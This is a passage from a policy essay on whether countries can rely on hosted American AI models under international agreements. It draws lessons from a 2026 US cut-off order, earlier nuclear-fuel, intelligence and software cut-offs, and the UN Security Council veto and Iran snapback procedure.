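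Europe's other options are slowly improving. The EU and Canada are planning a partnership that would strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Europe could also use Chinese models that anyone can download, since no foreign order could switch off a downloaded copy. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best of these models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. However, Reiners notes that Europe has only recently begun to share American worries about the security of Chinese technology.

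Reiners sees some sign that fear of losing customers can restrain Washington, as defenders of provider discretion expect. In 2025 the administration relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it thought scarcity would help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. In June 2026 the same concern did not stop it from ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign customer at once.

### The unpublished release framework

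Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework under which companies would show their most advanced models to the government before release. The order expressly stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to.

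Some features are known. Companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Axios reported that the text states that it does not restrict open models once they are released. A foreign government can therefore have some confidence about models it can already download, but it can't look up the rules for those it would have to rent.

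Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, considers the system voluntary in name only. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI's chief executive publicly called the limited release "bad news", but the company complied without being ordered to. A recipient waiting for a new model might never learn that Washington had asked the developer to hold it back.

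It is also unclear who counts as a trusted partner. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick used the phrase for approved American organisations, while OpenAI used it for selected early customers and at the G7 it referred to allies. A company from a trusted allied state could still be missing from the list for a particular model. Conner worries about favouritism even within the United States, since officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

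In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer affects verification as well as supply. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the June order covered every foreign person and made no exception for government testers. If an AI agreement relied on foreign inspectors to examine American models, the US government could stop their work with the same kind of letter.

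The Atlantic Council proposes dividing the government's role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already evaluates frontier models, would issue a written finding. The export-control bureau could restrict a model only based on that finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the company could appeal. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

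This would separate establishing the facts from deciding the penalty, much as a treaty with an independent verifier would, although both offices would still answer to the same president. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with the evaluators if what they disclose can lead to a ban. The time limit would have made no difference in June, because the government lifted its order after eighteen days.

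### What a nineteen-day interruption does to the bargain

A short interruption only slightly weakens a recipient's reason to keep its commitments. In the invented case used earlier, a recipient loses 100 if the provider cuts it off, and the provider punishes 80 per cent of breaches. Suppose that 100 is the loss from a full year without the model. The June interruption lasted nineteen days, about 5 per cent of a year, so a recipient would lose about 5 from a similar one.

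Let v be the chance of such an interruption in a given year. A recipient that complies expects to lose 5v. One that cheats expects to lose 80 for the breach, plus 5v in the 20 per cent of cases where it escapes punishment, for a total of 80 + v. Complying therefore reduces its expected loss by 80 − 4v. Even if an interruption were certain every year, the incentive to comply would fall only from 80 to 76. A permanent cut-off over an unrelated dispute would weaken that incentive far more.

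The interruption does more harm before the treaty exists. A government deciding whether to sign must ask what would happen to its hospitals and tax offices during those nineteen days, and whether the next stoppage would be as short. On the evening of 12 June, nobody outside Washington could have known how long this one would last. The letter gave no reason, and its wording, "until further notice", would also have fit a suspension meant to last years. Reiners may be right that coercion was not the motive, but a prudent recipient would still want a backup supplier or a binding limit on the provider's power before giving up its own AI programme.

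Such a government would learn almost nothing about the 80 per cent from the June suspension. The administration acted within about a day against an American company that it distrusted, over a flaw that Amazon had reported to it. It would need evidence from inside another country's data centres to act against a friendly state that had secretly exceeded a training limit, and it might decide that preserving the relationship mattered more.

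## Earlier cut-offs: nuclear fuel, intelligence and software

A recipient's fear of coercion is reasonable only if providers sometimes cut off supply for reasons other than a breach. The June 2026 suspension is a poor test of this because observers still disagree about the motive. The reason for the cut-off is much clearer in some older cases involving nuclear fuel, military intelligence and office software.

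Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace the power to cut others off to the uneven way global networks tend to grow. A bank gains most from joining the messaging system that other banks already use, so business collects at a few hubs, many of them in the United States. A government with legal authority over a hub can gather information from the traffic or shut others out of the network, if it has suitable laws and agencies. Some governments lack these and cannot easily exploit the hubs they host. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

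Hosted AI models fit this description well, since customers in many countries depend on a few American companies that are subject to one government. But a government that can exclude a customer may rarely want to, and the theory includes no estimate of how often it will.

### Fuel for the Tarapur reactors

In 1963 the United States and India signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement. American firms helped to build the Tarapur atomic power station, north of Bombay, and Washington promised it fuel until 1993, as ThePrint recounts. P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's foreign minister, later set out the main terms in Parliament of India's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply* (1981). The United States would supply low-enriched uranium, and India would run the station only on American fuel, so the contract itself made India dependent.

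India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water.

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which also created section 129. Under the new law, a state without recognised nuclear-weapon status could receive American reactor fuel only if it accepted international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. Inspectors already had access to Tarapur, but India refused to open its other sites.

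The bill began to affect deliveries before it became law. In March 1978 the Indian government told the Parliament of India (1978) that a consignment due the previous September had been late because the US Congress was still considering the legislation. President Jimmy Carter had promised Indian legislators in January that the fuel would come.

In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license the shipment of about 38 tonnes of nuclear fuel, and Carter overrode it. The commission and the State Department gave the Senate separate analyses of how the inspection rule applied. Congress could still block the shipment if both houses voted against it, and the House did so in September.

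Carter telephoned half a dozen senators. On 24 September, after more than seven hours of debate, the Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking the shipment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. If two senators had changed sides, India would have lost the fuel. Some supporters of the shipment argued that its opponents merely wanted to punish India for its close ties to the Soviet Union, which had nothing to do with the terms of the 1963 agreement.

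In *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (Carter, 1980), the White House welcomed the result, saying that it would support talks on bringing all of India's nuclear facilities under international inspection. The administration was encouraging a concession that the 1963 agreement had not required, using fuel that the United States had already promised in that agreement.

The reprieve was short. By April 1981 Indian legislators were debating reports that Washington had decided to end the supply, and France took it over in 1982. The dispute then moved to spare parts. In *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), nine U.S. senators objected that India had asked for reactor components while remaining outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

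Each side had a reasonable account of who broke the bargain. Americans could say that India had used civilian help, including American heavy water, to build an explosive, and that a supplier who ignored this would be helping a weapons programme even if none of the Tarapur fuel went into a bomb. Congress had also applied the new rule to every state in India's position. Indians could answer that they had kept the terms at Tarapur, and that the United States had changed its own law and then cited that law as a reason not to deliver the fuel.

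India had the better case under the 1963 agreement alone, because general treaty law does not let a state use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. The American case is stronger if the heavy water counts, because Washington could then treat the test as a breach of one agreement and respond under another. No court or neutral body ever ruled on the dispute.

An AI provider could do the same thing without acting in bad faith. A recipient might accept a limit on training runs in return for access to a hosted model. Years later, after an alarming incident, the provider's legislature might forbid service to any country that had not opened all its laboratories to inspectors. The recipient would then have to choose between making a new concession and losing the model, even though it had kept every promise.

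Economists call this a hold-up problem. Suppose the benefit is worth 60 to the recipient and its original commitments cost it 40. Before signing, it would accept extra demands costing up to 20. Suppose also that once it depends on the supply, an abrupt loss would do 50 of damage on top of the lost benefit. It would then accept extra demands costing up to 70. If a second supplier offered the original terms and switching cost 10, the first supplier could impose extra demands costing no more than 10.

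France was that second supplier, and India never agreed to open all its sites. India bargained harder in its 2008 agreement with the United States, obtaining American support for a strategic fuel reserve. The Congressional Research Service listed fuel supply among the issues the agreement raised for Congress. Access to a hosted model cannot be stockpiled the way uranium can, and countries that need uranium can now also turn to an international fuel bank.

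### Six days without American intelligence

On 5 March 2025, CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had suspended intelligence support and arms deliveries to Ukraine. The freeze followed a televised argument in the Oval Office in late February between President Donald Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Ratcliffe said Trump had questioned whether Zelenskyy was committed to peace. He also said Washington intended to work with Ukraine to lift the restrictions, according to Ukrinform's *US intel chief confirms end of pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine*.

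For three years American intelligence had warned Ukraine of Russian attacks. The warnings gave Ukrainians time to activate air defences, move important equipment and send civilians to shelter, according to Just Security. Nobody outside the two governments knew exactly how much intelligence sharing had stopped. A Just Security article expressed hope that the administration was still warning Ukraine of imminent strikes.

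American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March. The Independent's *US ends pause on intelligence and security assistance to Ukraine* quotes their joint statement, in which Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for an immediate 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same, and the United States agreed to lift the pause at once. Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, confirmed the next day that intelligence sharing had resumed.

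Carleton University takes the episode to show that a provider can use intelligence support as leverage, and the timing makes this hard to dispute. Washington restored the supply on the day Ukraine agreed to the US proposal, before Russia had accepted anything. Officials had not accused Ukraine of misusing the intelligence or breaking a promise about it. Anger may have been part of the reason for the freeze, but Washington lifted it in exchange for a change in Ukrainian policy.

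The case is a less direct warning about AI agreements because American intelligence was voluntary aid, and Ukraine had not accepted limits on its conduct in return. The demand also concerned the war that the intelligence was helping Ukraine to fight. A provider that took away a hospital's AI model to win a vote at the United Nations would be going considerably further. The Ukrainian case still shows that a provider may put pressure on a friendly country when that country is most dependent on it.

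It also shows that the length of an interruption can be a poor measure of its harm. The interruption lasted six days, less than a third of the time that Fable 5 was offline, but a missile warning withheld on 6 March was useless by 12 March. A recipient that used a hosted model to detect attacks on its power grid would face a similar risk.

### The prosecutor's email account

Governments can also act against a recipient through a company that has no complaint of its own. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and a former defence minister. Neither the United States nor Israel belongs to the court. On 6 February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions over the court's attempts to prosecute Americans and citizens of certain allies. The first person sanctioned was Karim Khan,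 the chief prosecutor.

In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his work email. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the address and forced him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment. In June its president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended services to the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*).

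Smith's denial does not settle the matter, because a company can close one person's account and continue to serve everyone else in the organisation.

British legislators raised the question again in February 2026. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward said the court had decided to end Khan's service in response to the sanction. One member objected that Khan was unlikely to have stopped using his own account, and that Microsoft had to follow the sanction. "We did," Milward replied, adding that the court could switch its own users on and off.

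Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register. The company still maintained that it had never stopped serving the court and that the court decided on its users' access.

Who disabled the account therefore remains unclear. In both versions, Khan lost it because of the sanction, after discussions between Microsoft and the court, and neither version includes an accusation that he had broken Microsoft's terms. By contrast, when an Israeli military unit lost some Microsoft services in 2025, Smith pointed to evidence about how the unit was using them.

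If Milward's account was right, the court's own administrators removed a user because they feared the consequences of keeping him, and Washington did not need the company to act. Under an AI agreement, a ministry might similarly drop a sanctioned scientist from its model account to protect everyone else's access. The provider could then truthfully say that it had never interrupted the service.

Other sanctioned officials lost more than email. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, said that companies cancelled her credit cards, including one issued in the Netherlands, and that she began to lose services from Amazon and Google (Cybernews, *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*).

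Prost and two other judges sued the administration. In November 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled that Trump had the authority to issue the order. Furman wrote that some people would call the sanctions regrettable departures from American tradition, but that the court was "not free to second-guess" them. The judges can still pursue their claim that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, acted arbitrarily in sanctioning them, according to *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* (Russak-Hoffman, 2026). They got a hearing more than a year after the first of them lost access, but a ruling on presidential authority does little to help a judge find out what rule she broke.

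### Sparing the software

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individual officials of the International Criminal Court to the court itself. This would ordinarily have required American technology companies to stop serving it. But the Treasury simultaneously issued a licence that lets them keep providing internet services, business software, data storage and related cloud services. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that the licence has no stated expiry date, though it does not cover people the United States has sanctioned individually.

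Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, told Cybernews that he sees the exemption as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence. If he is right, this is good evidence for defenders of provider discretion, because the administration wanted to hurt the court and had the legal power to cut off its software, but held back to protect American companies' business. The exemption came too late to keep the court as an office software customer, because the ICC had already replaced Microsoft's programs with openDesk, a German alternative.

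The administration kept other forms of pressure. A second licence, covering salaries, rent, insurance and most routine business, expires on 7 April 2027. The State Department has said it may adjust this licence depending on whether the court's member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Officials have reportedly demanded that the court drop its investigation of Israeli leaders and that its founding treaty exempt members of the administration from prosecution (Common Dreams, *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump*).

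These demands are stronger evidence of coercion than the case of Khan's email account, because Washington has attached a deadline to them. They also show how a provider can use a benefit as leverage without withdrawing it. The software licence has no end date, but the government that issued it can withdraw it, and the court's members know this as they consider the April deadline.

### A refinery in India and a sanction from Brussels

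Nayara Energy runs an oil refinery at Vadinar, on India's west coast. It owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and about 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned the company in a new round of measures against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it, WorldECR (2025) reported.

Microsoft then suspended Nayara's services, including email and Teams messaging. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data. It complained that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and petitioned the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services.

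The court notified Microsoft of the petition on 28 July. Two days later, before the hearing, Microsoft restored full access. Rediff (2025) reports that the court recorded the immediate complaint as resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and left Nayara free to return to court. Nayara described this as a decision in its favour, but the judges did not need to rule on whether the sanctions required Microsoft to cut off access.

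Microsoft confirmed that it had restored Nayara's services and said it was committed to its customers in India and worldwide, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Microsoft had interpreted the same sanctions in two ways within days, so the law probably left it some choice. A company that fears a fine may cut off service before studying the law closely. A recipient can therefore also be wrongly cut off without a government order.

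The pressure also came from outside the provider's home country. An American company had applied a European measure to an Indian customer because of who owned the customer's shares, in a dispute about Russia's war in Ukraine. Even if negotiators of an AI agreement obtained a perfect promise from Washington, the recipient could still be exposed to a third government with power over the same company.

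The customer fared better than in the other software case. Microsoft has a large business in India, and an Indian court could have ordered it to perform its contract. A recipient of AI benefits could strengthen its position by requiring the provider's company to accept the jurisdiction of local courts, but the company could then face conflicting orders from a local court and its home government.

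The damage from the suspension itself is harder to estimate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that the refinery had to scale back operations, but attributed this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions would have hurt Nayara even without the suspension.

### Cut-offs that never happened

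Tarapur is the only one of these cases in which the provider had a serious argument that the recipient had misused its help, and even there the 1963 agreement did not contain the condition that ended the supply. These cases do not show that most cut-offs are abusive. They are well known because somebody lost a supply and complained loudly, while the years in which a reactor received its fuel on time, or the quarrels during which email accounts kept working, are rarely recorded.

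At the British hearing on Microsoft, legislators recalled that in January 2026 Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs unless he obtained Greenland. He later backed away. The committee's chair asked what would prevent a future White House from suspending cloud services instead of imposing tariffs. Milward answered that technology is one of America's greatest exports and that a company which willingly cut off its customers would not survive for long. His company had an obvious interest in saying so. But in this serious dispute with close allies, the American government had threatened tariffs, and legislators raised it at a hearing about cloud services only because they were worried about a future suspension.

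A list of public cut-offs is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out the most successful threats. If a provider privately threatens to stop a supply and the recipient gives way, the supply continues and outsiders see nothing. This should happen more often when the recipient is more dependent. The list also leaves out disputes in which nobody made a threat.

No one can calculate a reliable cut-off rate from these cases without knowing how many supplies continued, or why. But even a fairly low rate would worry a government considering a long agreement. Suppose the chance of a cut-off unrelated to any breach is 1 per cent each year, independent of other years. Over 30 years, the intended life of the Tarapur agreement, a recipient would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one such cut-off. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be 79 per cent.

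## What a veto does: the UN Security Council and the Iran snapback

A recipient that fears losing its AI supply over an unrelated dispute might want the UN Security Council, not the provider, to decide on revocation. The Council's decisions bind every UN member, and it already receives the IAEA's reports of nuclear violations. However, any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and they include the two leading suppliers of AI, the United States and China.

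### When a veto protects and when it punishes

A binding decision needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members, and no permanent member can vote against it, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains. Britain, France and Russia are the other permanent members, and the ten elected members serve two-year terms. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal can still let it pass by abstaining.

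The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so two Security Council votes in 2026 with the same count had opposite results. In March, Russia and China objected to holding a meeting about sanctions on Iran. The Council voted eleven to two, with two abstentions, to go ahead, and the meeting took place, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. On 17 September, the count was the same on a proposal to extend the mandate of a panel of experts on those sanctions, but the proposal failed because the two votes against were vetoes, The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reported.

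A veto can only block a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when the Council decides nothing. Suppose inspectors accuse a recipient of exceeding its training limit. China, the recipient's patron, would support it whatever the evidence, and the United States, its rival, would always oppose it.

If the treaty requires a vote to cut the recipient off, China can veto the cut-off, and the benefit continues even if the other fourteen members are certain that the recipient cheated. If the treaty instead requires a vote to continue the benefit, the United States can veto it, and the recipient loses its supply even if the other fourteen members think it is innocent. China's support then counts as only one of the nine votes needed to continue the benefit.

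| Situation in the Council | Cutting off requires a vote | Continuing requires a vote |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent member always protects the recipient | Benefit continues, even after a proven breach | Benefit stops if another permanent member objects |
| One permanent member always opposes the recipient | Benefit continues unless at least eight others also want a cut-off and no permanent member objects | Benefit stops, even without a breach |
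| Seven members abstain | Benefit continues | Benefit stops |

When the recipient's friends and enemies are this reliable, neither rule gives it a reason to comply. In the invented case where it would lose 100 from a cut-off, it expects to lose nothing under the first rule and 100 under the second, whether or not it cheats.

Real patrons and rivals are less predictable. The slow council in the earlier example created an incentive to comply worth 40. A patron that blocks three cut-offs in four would reduce that incentive to 10. Suppose instead that the benefit stops automatically after 90 per cent of breaches, but a rival also has a 25 per cent chance of forcing a cut-off for its own reasons. If the two chances are independent, complying reduces the recipient's expected loss by 90 × 0.75, or about 68. The automatic rule deters cheating far better, but a recipient that keeps every promise now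 expects to lose 25 instead of nothing, and it may decide not to sign.

### Referrals that waited for the Council

Penalties for nuclear violations follow the first rule. The IAEA's Board of Governors can decide by majority vote to report a violation to the Security Council, which must then hold its own vote before imposing sanctions.

The Board reported North Korea in February 2003, after the country had expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council took no measures until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear device. No member vetoed a resolution on North Korea in those three years. China, North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, opposed sanctions, and other governments had little reason to propose a resolution that China would block. But the United States was also taking part in six-country talks that China hosted,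 and sanctions might have ended them. The threat of a veto and the hope of a deal were both reasons to wait, so it is hard to say how much of the delay each caused.

Iran's first referral moved faster. The Board found non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 through Resolution 1737, with Russia and China voting in favour. Negotiation took up most of the fifteen months between the finding and the sanctions, first with Iran and then over wording that all five permanent members could accept. Russia was building a reactor for Iran at the time, and the resolution exempted equipment for reactors of that type. The veto probably made the sanctions milder, but it did not prevent them.

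In June 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Council for secretly building what inspectors thought was very likely a nuclear reactor. Russia and China voted against the report but had no veto in the Board. The Council never acted on the report, and Syria escaped any penalty. Russia and China would probably have vetoed Council action, which gave other members a strong reason not to propose it. Israel had also destroyed the building in 2007, so the evidence was old, and a government could honestly doubt that sanctions would achieve much four years later.

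The Board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight abstentions. Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites that inspectors had been investigating since 2018.

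Inspectors spent about seven years on the evidence before the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The Board then put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live. This added fifteen months, as long as it took to go from a finding to sanctions in 2005 and 2006, even though no Board member has a veto. Rather than wait for the Council, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined in.

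The veto matters most for new sanctions. ABP Live reports that analysts have described the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Security Council as largely symbolic because Russia and China can block such sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

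Abolishing the veto would not make such a system fast, because inspectors would still need time to gather evidence and governments to negotiate.

### Removing the monitors

A permanent member can also weaken a penalty that is already in force. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored UN sanctions on North Korea for fourteen years. The sanctions stayed in force because they did not need renewal.

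Russia had a direct interest in the panel's work. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a newsletter article strongly critical of both governments, notes that the panel's last report confirmed several Russian violations of the sanctions in cooperation with North Korea. Russia was protecting an ally when it closed the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria in 2017, but the investigators it removed in 2024 had reported on Russia itself.

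An AI provider with a veto could do the same. If a verifier reported that the provider had stopped a recipient's service without cause, the provider could refuse to renew the verifier's mandate. The treaty would still oblige the provider to supply the service, but no official body would monitor whether it did.

### How the Iran snapback worked

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The deal resembles an AI benefit agreement, with sanctions relief as the benefit.

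If restoring the sanctions had required an ordinary vote, Russia or China could have protected Iran after a breach. The negotiators designed the snapback clause so that no Council member could veto the return of sanctions, as JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* explains. Security Council Resolution 2231 put the clause into effect in four steps:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
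2. A 30-day clock starts.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council adopts the resolution, the relief continues. If it does not, the earlier sanctions return automatically at the end of the 30 days.

No inspector or court has to confirm the breach. Because a permanent member can veto the resolution in the third step, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone by sending the notice and then voting no. Germany could also send the notice, but it has no veto and would have needed others to defeat the resolution.

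The United States tried to use the snapback procedure in August 2020. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Nearly every other Council member rejected this argument, including Britain and France, and the Council's president declined to put a resolution to a vote. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but most governments did not treat them as in force. The procedure had removed the veto over the outcome, but states still disagreed about who could start the process, and the resolution named no one to settle that dispute.

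Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they sent their own notice in August 2025. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief, with four members in favour and nine against. A week later it also rejected a Russian and Chinese text that would have postponed the deadline. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

Neither text came close to nine votes, so Britain and France did not need their vetoes. The 2025 snapback has more legitimacy than the rule guaranteed, because a clear majority of the Council refused to prolong the sanctions relief. Under the same rule, the sanctions would still have returned if fourteen members had wanted to continue the relief and Britain alone had objected.

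The power to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, so the three governments had only weeks to act before they lost their leverage. An AI treaty with a fixed end date could give a provider the same incentive to declare a breach before its power to do so expired, even if another month of inspections might settle the facts.

### Sanctions that two permanent members reject

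Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. At the March 2026 meeting, Russia argued that the United States had abandoned the deal. It said the three European governments had broken the deal so often that they had "stripped themselves" of the right to use the snapback. France replied that it had never violated its obligations. China blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis and condemned Israel and the United States for attacking Iran while talks were under way.

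Both governments also rely on the resolution's expiry date. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council in September that "Security Council Resolution 2231 expired on Oct 18, 2025," as quoted in Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*. Russia added that the Council had finished with the matter and removed it from its agenda, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

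The argument from the expiry date is weak on its own. If the snapback was valid, the old sanctions returned three weeks before Resolution 2231 expired, and its expiry did not end them; otherwise, they never returned. The dispute therefore depends on whether the three European governments were entitled to send the notice, a legal question that no court has answered.

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could block almost everything that required a later decision. Council members must agree on a chair for the 1737 Committee, which oversees the sanctions. By September 2026 they had not done so, so the committee, without a chair, could not do any work. In March, Pakistan's delegate told the Council that the dispute was also holding up the appointment of chairs for its other committees. In April the UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates for the panel of experts,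 and Russia and China rejected them all, diplomats told The National.

The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September unless the Council renewed it, which allowed Russia and China to veto the renewal nine days earlier. *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (The Siasat Daily, 2026) reports that the panel had never started work because the Council never approved its members.

The sanctions returned by default because only a vote could have stopped them, while the committee and the panel failed because they needed agreement to function. Drafters who want an automatic penalty would need to make the monitoring automatic too, including by keeping the chair in office until members choose a successor.

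It is unclear how far states have applied the restored sanctions, partly because no UN panel monitors this. The measures include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain Iranian assets abroad. In June 2026 France read a statement to reporters at the UN on behalf of eight governments, including those of the United States, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reported that the statement called on all UN members to implement the sanctions fully. This appeal suggests that some members were not doing so.

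Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, claimed that Russia had sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. He also accused Iran of exporting arms to Russia, Venezuela and countries in Africa. If he is right, Russia, a permanent member of the Council, has ignored the arms embargo from the beginning. But his government is at war with Iran, and the Council never appointed the independent experts who could have tested his claims.

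Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has met after every veto to discuss it. The meeting on the Iran panel, on 1 October, obliged Russia and China to defend their votes before the whole membership, but the Assembly cannot overturn a veto. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, Britain told the meeting that the sanctions remain binding on every state and admitted that the Council's work would be harder without the panel.

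Western governments are now looking for substitutes outside the Council. Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported an American plan for a new group of states to monitor the sanctions. Waltz said Washington would invite others to join but did not explain how the group would work. A similar team replaced the North Korea panel after Russia's veto. Such a team can collect evidence, but states that oppose the sanctions can dismiss its reports as one-sided more easily than those of a panel appointed by the whole Council.

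The United States has also continued to act under its own law. In November 2026 it used an executive order to sanction an Indian couple, several associated companies and a Turkish firm for allegedly helping Iran ship oil or run its airlines, according to Republic World's *United States Announces Fresh Iran-Related Sanctions, Says Treasury Dept*. Foreign companies may fear losing access to American customers and banks more than they fear a UN committee without a chair. The automatic UN penalty therefore relies heavily on the power of one of the states that wanted it.

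### A provider that can both accuse and veto

If an AI agreement copied the Iran procedure, any participating state could report significant non-performance, and the recipient would lose its chips and model access after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue them. The United States could send the notice and then veto the continuation, even if inspectors had found nothing wrong.

The recipient would gain a month to argue its case and look for another supplier. That is better than what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers had no warning. But Washington would still have almost as much freedom to decide as it has under American export law, and a provider doesn't need a treaty to have that freedom.

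In one respect, a snapback would leave the recipient worse off than if a provider acted alone. A provider that cuts off a benefit it owes normally takes a legal risk, and other suppliers can step in. A snapback would make the cut-off lawful even if the accusation was false. If the Council's decision also bound every other supplier, as its sanctions bind every UN member, one provider's accusation would cut the recipient off from all of them.

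Under the opposite default, a provider could suspend the benefit at once but would have to resume supply after 30 days unless the Council voted to extend the suspension. China could then veto the extension to protect a friendly recipient, and the United States would have to resume supplying a state that inspectors had caught cheating, which no American government is likely to accept.

A recipient that was wrongly cut off couldn't rely on the Council for help either. The United States could veto any resolution that condemned it for the cut-off or ordered it to restore the supply, and China could do the same if it cut off its own customers. The UN Charter does require a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on binding measures, which a recipient without a model would need.

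Other suppliers would not have this protection. The Netherlands makes equipment that chip factories need, and South Korea makes memory for AI chips. The Council could condemn either country for withholding supplies unless a permanent member vetoed the resolution. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that permanent membership still reflects the balance of power in 1945. The veto would protect the two largest AI suppliers only because they were among the victors of the Second World War.

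To reduce these dangers, the treaty could require a finding from an independent verifier before any provider could send the notice that starts the countdown. It could also let the benefit continue unless at least two major powers objected. Requiring two objections instead of one would reduce wrongful cut-offs from 41 per cent to 8 per cent, as in the earlier example of five holders of chip keys.

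That improvement depends on the powers deciding independently. Russia and China voted the same way in every vote on Iran in 2026, and a recipient that had offended one of them could expect both to oppose it. The same is true of the United States and its closest allies.

States could not make these changes inside the Security Council. Amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so any of them could block a reform of the veto. The parties to an AI agreement would need to set up their own council with its own voting rule. They could still report breaches to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, but they would not have to wait for the Security Council to respond.

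### What the Council did about AI in September 2026

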